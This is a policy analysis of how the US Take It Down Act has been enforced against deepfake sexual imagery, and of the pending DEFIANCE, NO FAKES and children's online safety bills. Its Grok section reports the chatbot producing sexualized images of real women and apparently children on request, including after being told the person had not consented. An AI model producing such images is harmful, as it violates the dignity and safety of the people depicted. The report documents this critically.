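Federal prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions against a handful of people and two websites. By early December 2026, more than six months after the removal duty took effect, the FTC had not announced a fine or a lawsuit against any platform under the Act. The worry that the agency would punish unfriendly platforms and spare friendly ones is therefore still untested.

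### The first defendants

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he sent at least six women harassing messages that included nude images of them, some real and some forged. He made pornographic videos that appeared to show one woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also put the faces of boys from his community onto other bodies in sexual videos. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone.

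404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. Little of that sentence can be credited to the Act. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, lists the charges as one count of publishing forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one concerning the abuse images of children. The Act's maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must come from the other charges. Most of the harassment also took place before the Act became law on 19 May 2025, and police arrested Strahler on federal charges that June.

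A missing law also doesn't explain why he was able to continue for so long. Local police questioned him two days after the first woman came to them, and he admitted sending the messages, according to Beck. He received a municipal charge and an order to stay away from her. About three months later, her co-workers began receiving the images.

Two cases in Brooklyn are a better test, because the defendants are charged only under the Act. On 20 May 2026 prosecutors announced the arrests of Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon published at least 360 albums of forgeries showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50. Both men are presumed innocent.

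Shannon's alleged victims were mostly famous, but some of Hernandez's were private individuals. Beck reports that one album used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. If the allegations are true, Hernandez did roughly what the man in the earlier example did to his colleague. Federal law did not clearly cover that earlier case, and the Act has changed what prosecutors can do about such conduct.

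Offenders can be hard to identify. The FBI connected Shannon to his account partly by comparing his profile picture with his driver's licence records, which would not have worked on someone more careful. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warned that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

Beck counted three defendants charged under the Act by July 2026. That number understates federal action against forged nudes, because prosecutors can use other statutes. In northern Georgia, they brought a cyberstalking charge against a New York man who had posted AI-generated nude images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Cyberstalking normally carries up to five years in prison, compared with two under the Act, so prosecutors have good reason to prefer it when they can prove a course of harassment. The Act is most useful when someone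 publishes images without repeatedly harassing a particular victim, which describes the Brooklyn cases fairly well. Federal prosecutors are much less likely to charge a teenager who forges a single picture of a classmate.

### Seizing websites

In June 2026 federal agents seized the domain names of two sites, CFAKE and SOCFAKE, which published sexual forgeries of actresses, journalists, athletes, legislators and several countries' first ladies. Visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first domain seizure for violating the Take It Down Act.

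Italian police had alerted American investigators to the site, and the Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under an international convention on cybercrime. French police then arrested a man in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency. To seize the domains, American agents needed only a warrant, which a judge grants on finding probable cause to believe that a crime is taking place. Because this standard is far lower than proof at trial, and a warrant does not require a defendant whom American police can reach, seizure is one of the few practical answers to a site run from abroad.

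The seizure's effect is limited. Seizing a site's address redirects it to a government notice, but copies of the files may survive elsewhere, and an operator who is still free can register a new address. Official descriptions of the site's size also differ too widely to estimate how much material the seizure took offline. According to TechSpot, the Justice Department referred to thousands of forgeries, while prosecutors in New Jersey referred to hundreds of thousands of images and videos.

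Later website seizures are not evidence that the Act has been enforced. In September, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg, a state prosecutor, announced the seizure of 12 celebrity deepfake sites containing the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). In October, federal prosecutors in Virginia seized two domains tied to a business that sold sexual images stolen from the accounts of women and girls, and French police arrested its suspected administrator. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), mentions neither the Act nor AI. It directs victims to a new FBI page for reporting intimate images published without consent, and reports made there could eventually provide useful figures.

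### The FTC and the platforms

In the week before the removal duty took effect, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminders to 15 large companies, among them Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal. In these warning letters, FTC staff referred to "potential violations" and wrote that they had "reason to believe" the companies were covered platforms, which is not a formal decision.

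A company could respond to such a letter by adding a removal form to its site and still sell fake nudes. The form would fix the failure the FTC identified, but the customer would already have a copy of the picture.

The FTC's complaint site accepts reports about platforms that fail to remove an image in time and about platforms with no process for requesting removal. The FTC (2026) said in May that it was actively monitoring compliance and investigating violations. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still encouraging people to come forward.

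The closest the FTC has come to a lawsuit in this area was in October, when a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the agency's request. The FTC (2026) accused the company of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. This was a deception case against a business selling help to victims, and the agency could have brought it without the Take It Down Act.

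Six months is not long for an FTC investigation, and the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the absence of a case doesn't show that it is ignoring complaints or that platforms are complying. For now, the only visible pressure on a large platform is the threat of civil penalties. That threat could be a strong incentive if a company expects the FTC to count each ignored request separately, but a weak one if it expects no case.

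### Grok

The largest known episode of AI-made sexual imagery since the Act became law happened after its criminal offences took effect but before platforms had to remove anything under it. In late December 2025, almost five months before the removal requirement began, X had just made it easier to alter photographs with Grok, which is developed by X's owner, Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent underwear. Grok posted the result publicly in the same conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it.

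Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted come from sampling. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026) that Grok posted about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, and used an AI model to help classify the sample. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, out of 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days.

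The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so it is much less precise than the total. The researchers did not examine the users' instructions, so they could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of invented people. They also counted people in underwear and swimwear as "sexualized", so many of the 3 million images would fall outside the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image. Nobody has published a reliable count of the images that would meet that definition. The headline figures therefore do not measure violations of the Act, though even a small fraction of the total would be a large number.

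On 9 January, X first responded by limiting image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, but left other routes to the tool open. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said the same day that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. After X announced the new limits, Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues. In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests, often after the reporters had told it that the person had not consented. Grok sent these images privately to the person asking, so the limits on public posts had reduced the publication of such images more than their production.

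Foreign governments acted quickly. On 2 January India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it about a week later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Both laws require large services to assess and reduce risks in advance, so the regulators could examine whether X had considered the feature's effects before releasing it. In early February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider criminal investigation. The British government also rushed to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without consent, which the American statute does not cover.

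The most visible official response in the United States came from the states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a demand to stop. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualized images of her. Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC announced a case against the company under the Take It Down Act. The FTC could not yet enforce the removal duty, and prosecutors would have found it hard to prove that the company knew about particular pictures. The episode helped the DEFIANCE Act pass the Senate on 13 January.

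If the removal duty had been in force, it would have helped individual women whose pictures were explicit enough to qualify. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures imply that Grok was posting more than 17,000 images an hour, about 11,000 of them sexualized, and a law that relies on victims to request removal after publication can't keep up with that. The most effective intervention was a change to the tool, which the Act doesn't empower any authority to order. State and local officials have since targeted tools more directly. San Francisco's city attorney told Apple and Google in July to remove 13 nudify apps from their stores, according to Beck. Minnesota has banned the technology, and xAI is challenging that law in court, according to *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026).

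### Is there more of it, or less?

The most frequently quoted American figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from technology companies. It received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, including 485,000 in the first half of that year.

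Most of the recent growth in these numbers comes from Amazon's scans of data collected to train its AI models, rather than from a surge in AI-made abuse images. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had submitted the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding known abuse images in that data. The images are real evidence of abuse and worth removing from training data, but AI had not necessarily made any of them. A report "involving generative AI" can also concern a user who typed an illegal request or uploaded an existing picture to a chatbot. The yearly totals therefore mainly reflect how many companies have started looking for such material and where they look.

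The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, avoids that problem because its analysts examine suspected material themselves. They identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. They may have searched harder in the second year, but an increase that large probably reflects a real change, since convincing video generators became widely available in between. These counts are still a poor measure of the Take It Down Act's effect, because the Act's crimes exclude images that already count as child pornography and the foundation's work doesn't cover adults.

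Surveys measure ordinary teenagers' experience more directly. In 2023, Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,040 American children aged 9 to 17. About one in ten said they knew of peers who had used AI to make nude images of other children. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About one in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and about one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves.

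These results indicate that the problem extends beyond a few notorious school cases. They can't show a trend, because the ages and questions changed between surveys, or measure the Act's effect, because Thorn did the fieldwork for both before it became law. Repeating the second survey would help, but its size limits what it could detect. If 6 percent of 1,200 respondents report being victims in one year and 5 percent of another 1,200 do so later, chance could easily produce that one-point difference. The true rate would have to fall by roughly a third before two surveys of this size could reliably show it.

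### Do platforms remove the images?

The best test of whether platforms remove reported images predates the Act. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. Within 25 hours X had removed all the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

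Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 25 to 0. Most likely, X responded to the copyright complaints because it risked legal liability if it ignored a valid notice, whereas its nudity policy was voluntary. If so, the experiment is good evidence for the theory behind the Take It Down Act, that platforms respond faster to a legal duty. But the experiment covered only one platform, and X may have treated complaints about unfamiliar, invented women differently from complaints by real women.

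Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit since 19 May 2026, perhaps because the Act makes the experiment awkward to repeat. A valid request requires a good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent, which researchers could not honestly supply for an invented woman or for a volunteer who agreed to the posting. Researchers would do better to work with victims' organizations and record when real requests go in and when the images come down. The results would be less tidy than an experiment's, because victims differ in what they report and to whom, but they would measure compliance with the duty Congress created.

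Evidence of wrongful removal is even scarcer. No public count exists of lawful pictures deleted because of the Act, and the people affected may not know, since platforms need not explain why a post disappeared. Bluesky's brief removal of the Trump and Musk forgery in 2025 came before the removal duty applied. The nearest comparison is copyright. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search service. Nearly 30 percent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own.

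The rate may well be lower for intimate images. Companies send copyright notices automatically and in bulk, whereas a woman asking for the removal of her own nude picture is usually right about what it shows. But the Take It Down Act lacks copyright law's safeguards against false claims, and the copyright figures are still a reason not to assume that mistakes and abuse will be rare.

### The precedent of FOSTA

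The Take It Down Act has a precedent in FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after years of complaints about advertisements on the website Backpage. FOSTA made it a federal crime to operate an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a heavier penalty for aggravated cases. It also narrowed Section 230 so that some victims could sue. Both laws passed by huge margins.

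Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision in one case. They told the auditors that the provision was relatively new and that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. One person had sought damages under the new civil provision, and a court had dismissed the claim. Federal agents had seized Backpage days before the president signed FOSTA.

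The law nevertheless changed what services did. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the final Senate vote, saying it could not risk liability for what some users might post. This removed a great deal of lawful material. The commercial sex market also spread across more sites, many hosted abroad, and the auditors reported that this made it harder for police to gather tips and evidence.

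The Take It Down Act has already done better than FOSTA on criminal enforcement. Prosecutors charged three people and seized two domains under it in little more than a year, and its offence fills a larger gap than FOSTA's did, since older laws often failed to reach forged images of adults. The two laws are more alike in how they may affect platforms. A service that fears liability may change its behaviour long before any agency brings a case, and the changes may help victims, remove lawful speech, or both. The lack of an FTC fine is therefore weak evidence of how the Act has affected platforms.

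### What would show an effect

Platforms already have some of the necessary information, including how many requests they received, how long they took to act on each, how many they refused and why, and how often the same picture reappeared. The Act does not require them to publish any of this, but the FTC could demand it under its separate power to order companies to file special reports. The agency could also publish the complaints from its own site, broken down by platform and with their outcomes. Readers would need the request totals to interpret those complaints, because a hundred complaints about a service that received a million requests would mean something very different from a hundred about one that received two hundred.

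Europe has gone further on disclosure. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict content. The database's categories include intimate images shared without consent and deepfakes of that kind. Platforms classify their own decisions, so the quality of the data varies. The database also omits refusals, so it would not show how often a platform ignored a victim. But it would let a researcher see whether removals in a category jumped after a particular date, which nobody can currently do for the American law.

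Removal figures would not show whether people are making fewer forgeries. The most practical ways to measure that are to repeat surveys with the same questions and larger samples, and to track traffic to the services that make the images. The publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Anyone could repeat that count, though it would miss phone apps, general chatbots such as Grok, and models that people run on their own computers.

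Even a clear fall in harm would be hard to attribute to the Take It Down Act. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in early May 2025, about a week after the House passed the Act and before Trump signed it. Its closing notice cited the loss of a critical service provider and of data. The provider may have been reacting to the coming law, to journalists who were about to identify one of the site's operators, or to something else.

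## What would the DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act add?

Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors and the FTC decide whether anyone is punished over a forged nude. The DEFIANCE Act would let the person in the picture sue whoever made or spread it. The NO FAKES Act goes well beyond sexual images and would give everyone a property right in realistic AI copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms could owe damages for leaving up unauthorised copies.

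### Who could sue under the DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would amend a 2022 law on leaked intimate images. That law left it unclear whether a real face on a generated body counted. The bill adds a definition of "intimate digital forgery" that covers an intimate image falsely representing either the person or "the conduct or content that makes the visual depiction intimate", so a generated body would plainly qualify. As under the Take It Down Act, the forgery must be able to fool a reasonable person. Under the bill, however, labels and context make no difference, so labelling the picture "AI-generated" would not protect the person who posted it.

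Under the DEFIANCE Act, the victim of a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed it, knowingly asked for and received it, or made or kept it intending to disclose it. The defendant must have known that she had not consented or recklessly ignored it, which roughly means that he saw a serious risk that she had not agreed and went ahead anyway. Unlike a prosecutor under the Take It Down Act, she would not have to prove either that he meant to harm her or that he did.

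The bill also allows a suit over a forgery that the maker never planned to share, but only if he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it harmed the person depicted or was reasonably likely to harm her. A man who kept the image on his laptop could argue that it was unlikely to hurt anyone because nobody else was meant to see it. The bill's findings give his argument some support, since they describe the harm done by forgeries that people share, obtain, or make in order to share, but don't mention forgeries made for private use. Even so, this provision would cover conduct that the Take It Down Act doesn't.

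Under the DEFIANCE Act, a plaintiff who won could take either a fixed $150,000, the same sum as under the 2022 law, or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The fixed sum would rise to $250,000 if his conduct was related to his own actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of her, or directly caused someone else to commit or attempt one of these acts against her. Because people often use forgeries to harass, many plaintiffs could plausibly claim the higher sum. The court could also award punitive damages and her legal costs, and order the defendant to destroy the image. If she sued the operator of a paid site for his profits, she would have to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses.

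Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovered the violation or the day she turned 18, whichever came later. A girl who learned of a forgery at 14 could sue until she was 28.

Many victims hesitate to sue because a lawsuit is public and can draw new attention to the picture. The 2022 law already permits pseudonyms. The DEFIANCE Act would also expressly allow judges to have identifying details blacked out or filed under seal, and to keep the images in the court's custody while the two sides exchange evidence. Judges could decide whether to grant these protections, so a lawyer could not promise a client anonymity.

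### A maker she can name and a maker she cannot

Suppose the bill had been law when the man in the earlier example forged a nude of his 30-year-old colleague and posted it on a forum under her name. He boasted about it to a co-worker, who told her. She sues him in federal court and asks to appear as Jane Doe. The co-worker's testimony and the files on the man's computer show that he made and posted the picture. She never agreed to it, and he had no reason to think she had. She should win her legal fees and $150,000, or $250,000 if he had also been harassing her at work.

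A victim who wins a judgment may still be unable to collect the money. If the defendant has a house and a salary, a lawyer may well take her case expecting to be paid at the end. If he is a student with no savings, the judgment may be worth very little, and lawyers will know that before they agree to represent her.

If an anonymous account posted the picture, she can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the forum, but judges often want evidence for a claim before they let a plaintiff identify an anonymous speaker. The forum may have only a disposable email address and an IP address. She would then need a second subpoena for the internet provider, which may have deleted its records or may turn out to be a privacy service abroad. The ten-year limit keeps running during this search, because it starts when she discovers the violation, not when she learns who committed it.

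The DEFIANCE Act gives this second woman no special procedure for finding him. It also places no duty on the forum and makes no exception to Section 230, so the forum would normally remain immune. She could still use the Take It Down Act to get the picture removed, and she could sue anyone who had knowingly reposted it under a real name. According to the bill's findings, victims "may not be able to determine who has created the content", but none of its remedies addresses this problem.

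### Two Senate votes and no House vote

The Senate's first attempt to pass the DEFIANCE Act failed in June 2024, when Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to a request for unanimous consent from its sponsor, the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, according to Axios' *Catch me up* (2024). Semblen reports her concern that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. That worry seems weak under the current text, because a platform would be liable only if it knowingly disclosed a forgery, and it could usually rely on Section 230 as well. A company whose own chatbot generated the image would face more legal risk.

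The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection in July 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). The House never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026 during the outcry over Grok.

At first the House looked receptive. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the bill in January that he was "certainly in favor of it", according to Garcia in *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*. On 22 January Paris Hilton joined the bill's lead House sponsors, New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Florida Republican Laurel Lee, at a press conference that Ocasio-Cortez's office publicised. Mollenkamp reported that the sponsors said they were making progress with House leaders.

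Six months later there was still no vote. In July, four people working closely on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a legislative victory before a possible 2028 presidential campaign. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarizes the Politico report, which also said the bill had nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties. Laurel Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay and that such political considerations should not prevent a vote.

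No House leader has publicly given that reason, or any other. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important and said he was discussing it with Lee, but offered no timetable. Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* reports that Johnson told reporters he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. His answer doesn't explain much, because the Senate's text is at the House desk and he can bring it up without waiting for Jordan.

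Politico's sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so they had an interest in embarrassing the leadership. But their explanation fits the contrast with the Take It Down Act, which had a Republican lead sponsor in the House and the First Lady's support, and reached the floor within four months. Leaders may also simply have had other priorities. If they wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez a win, that motive will no longer matter once her party takes control of the House in January.

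Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November for another news conference with Ocasio-Cortez (photographs in Williams, 2026, *Capitol Lens*). She also met Johnson, according to TMZ's *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026). OpenAI said the next day that the House should pass the bill, but the House had still not voted by 2 December. By then, Semblen, which classifies members of Congress only by their own quoted words, had found eight supporters and no opponents, and classified everyone else as not on record.

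### A property right in a face and a voice

U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would protect people against unauthorised "digital replicas". A replica is a newly made, highly realistic computer-generated version of a recognisable person's voice or appearance. It must either put them in a recording or image in which they did not perform or appear, or materially change the character of a real performance. A singer's cloned voice on a new song would qualify, as would a fake video of a dentist endorsing toothpaste. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorise the use of their voice or appearance in a replica.

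The right would work much like other property, with limits meant to stop people from signing away control of their voice or likeness. A living person could license it but not sell it. An adult's licence could last at most ten years and would have to be written, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A child's licence would end after five years or at age eighteen, whichever came first, and would need a court's approval. Union contracts that cover digital replicas would be exempt from these rules. A company could keep using a replica after the licence expired, as long as it followed the licence's terms.

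The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that EFF and Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, are concerned about "click-wrap" licences, in which people agree to terms by clicking a button. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so an app might obtain a valid licence from a user who never read it. The requirement that a licence describe the uses would protect such users only if judges interpreted it strictly.

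After a person's death, the right would pass to whoever inherited it. It would last ten years, and the owner could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, by showing that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. The committee's version counts the continued sale of a recognisable recording or film as such use. The estate of a singer whose albums are still on sale could therefore renew easily, while the family of an ordinary person usually could not.

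Anyone who made an unauthorised replica available to the public could be liable if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who made a replica but kept it private would not be liable. The bill would also be a poor fit for a criminal who clones a grandson's voice for a single phone call, even though *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes her naming scammers among the bill's targets.

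Companies that supply the software would be liable only if their product was mainly designed for making unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. An app that imitated one singer could meet this test, but a general image generator would not. A nudify app that works on anybody's photograph might not meet it either, because it is not aimed at any identified person.

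### What platforms would have to do

Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property law, and the text of the NO FAKES Act defines it as such a law. A platform that left an unauthorised replica up after receiving a proper notice could therefore owe damages, whereas platforms would rarely owe them under the DEFIANCE Act. The notice can come from the person depicted, someone acting for them, or the company that owns the relevant rights.

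The platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible, with no fixed limit like the Take It Down Act's 48 hours. Services built mainly around user uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to find and remove matching copies uploaded later. In the earlier school example, the platform would have to catch the identical picture that another student reposted on Friday, even if the victim did not file a second request.

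The injured party could claim actual damages plus the violator's profits, or the following fixed amounts if they were higher.

| Who made the replica available | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

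A person who posted something lawful could object, but the objection would need a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and contact details that the platform must pass to the complainant if it decides to restore the material. The original complaint needs only an electronic signature. Even after a valid objection, the platform could leave the material down, and it would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it. The bill does set a penalty of at least $25,000 for each dishonest notice or objection, a safeguard that the Take It Down Act lacks.

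The NO FAKES Act exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage when they are relevant to the subject. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical films can use replicas and fictionalise to some degree, unless viewers would wrongly think the person took part. None of these exemptions covers replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct, so nobody could defend a pornographic deepfake of a politician as satire.

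A comedian might post a realistic video of a senator singing about his donors, and the senator's office might send the platform a notice asserting that no exemption applies. Even if the platform's lawyers think the video is parody, a judge could later disagree, and leaving it up could then cost $25,000. Removing it would cost nothing. The NO FAKES Act limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but that does not appear to help here, because the video is obviously a replica and the only doubt is whether it is parody. Many platforms would therefore take it down.

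The DEFIANCE Act would leave equally protective state laws alone, but NO FAKES would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. It would still preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and state statutes specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on voices and likenesses that was one of the bill's models, would therefore survive, but a state that passed a similar law today could not apply it to songs.

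### Performers, record companies and victims

Sponsors of NO FAKES present it as a bill for everyone. Madeleine Dean, one of its House sponsors, said it would "defend against sexually explicit deepfakes" as well as protect artists, according to *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, from Representative Salazar's office. It would help some victims of sexual forgeries, particularly those who cannot identify the person who posted the picture. A victim could file her removal notice with a court clerk, swear that she wanted the poster's name only to protect her rights, and obtain a subpoena to the platform without having to persuade a judge. The same procedure could help a politician unmask an anonymous satirist, although the politician would risk a penalty for a false notice.

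Under the NO FAKES Act, a deepfake victim who identified the person responsible could claim fixed damages of $5,000, compared with at least $150,000 under the DEFIANCE Act. She would have three years after discovering the deepfake to sue, without the DEFIANCE Act's privacy protections for plaintiffs. Other terms suit the entertainment business better. A record company with an exclusive contract could sue in its own name over a clone of its artist's voice, and a star whose likeness earns millions could claim actual losses far above the fixed amounts.

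The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, after adding protection for purely coincidental resemblances to people who are not famous. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, feared the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the text had improved but wanted its obligations better suited to music streaming services, game developers and platforms of different sizes. Ted Cruz and the Missouri Republican Eric Schmitt also had reservations. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that senators with concerns said they believed these could be resolved before a full Senate vote. A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, so the several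 accounts that call it "unanimous" overstate how settled the committee was.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the NO FAKES Act. The Recording Industry Association of America also backs it, and its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, cited a figure that 92 percent of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, as IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reports. That figure does not measure support for the bill. YouTube and TikTok have also endorsed it, perhaps because large platforms already match uploads against copyrighted material and would find a clear procedure easier to comply with than a smaller competitor would.

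NetChoice, a technology industry group, opposes the bill as written. It argues that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material, and the comedian's case suggests that this is right. It also argues that the procedure for objecting is unworkable, which the notary requirement supports, at least for ordinary users. Its third argument is that the bill would not create the uniform national standard its sponsors promised, and the older state laws that would survive support this. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, EFF and Public Knowledge also doubt that the exemptions protect enough speech.

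Groups that worry about online speech have found the DEFIANCE Act much easier to support. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which opposed the Take It Down Act's removal requirement, endorsed the 2024 version because it expected the bill to have little effect on valuable speech. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, likes the current bill because it targets the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms that carry them. Fight for the Future supports it partly because it is specific. RAINN, which works against sexual violence, also backs it, because it would let survivors hold offenders to account themselves.

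*Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, from Senator Heinrich's office, lists Mike Lee among the DEFIANCE Act's cosponsors. His position is consistent, because a suit against a man who forged a nude threatens very little speech that anyone wants to defend, whereas a removal system for every realistic imitation will also remove some jokes. The DEFIANCE Act's focus on individual offenders reassures its supporters, but it also means the Act would do little for a victim who cannot find the offender.

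## Why do the House and the Senate disagree on children's online safety?

The DEFIANCE Act targets individuals who make or spread forged images, while the children's online safety bills target companies, mostly for how they design social media rather than for what generative AI produces. Both chambers want platforms to give children safer default settings and parents more control. They disagree mainly about a duty of care in product design, which only the Senate's bill includes.

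### How much of this is about AI?

The House bill in the Congressional Record (2026) lists the "design features" that worry its sponsors: infinite scrolling, autoplay, rewards for frequent use, notifications, badges, filters that change how a person looks, and personalized recommendation systems. A recommendation system uses what a platform knows about a user to choose which posts or accounts to show them. On large platforms it is normally a machine-learning model, so it is AI in the usual technical sense, as are some appearance filters. Badges and infinite scrolling don't require AI. The bill also defines an algorithm so broadly that a simple rule putting the most popular posts first would count.

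Only one of the House bill's seven titles regulates generative AI directly, by setting rules for chatbots. Passing either chamber's bill would therefore be limited evidence that Congress can regulate generative AI. It would be better evidence that Congress can hold companies responsible for software that adapts to each user. Holding companies responsible for such software is also much of the difficulty in regulating chatbots.

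### The Senate's duty of care

Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) wrote the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), platforms would have to "exercise reasonable care" when building or introducing design features to avoid exposing minors to listed harms.

The House bill and KOSA both cover severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, tobacco, alcohol, gambling, and financial harm from deceptive practices. KOSA also covers eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, and compulsive use of the platform. It covers depression and anxiety only if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use.

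KOSA's duty of care comes from negligence law. A carmaker has to take sensible precautions against foreseeable accidents, but it isn't to blame for every crash. Similarly, a platform would not violate KOSA merely because a child who used it became ill. An enforcer would have to show that the company failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. With this approach, Congress doesn't have to predict the next harmful feature, but a company may learn only in court whether its precautions were good enough.

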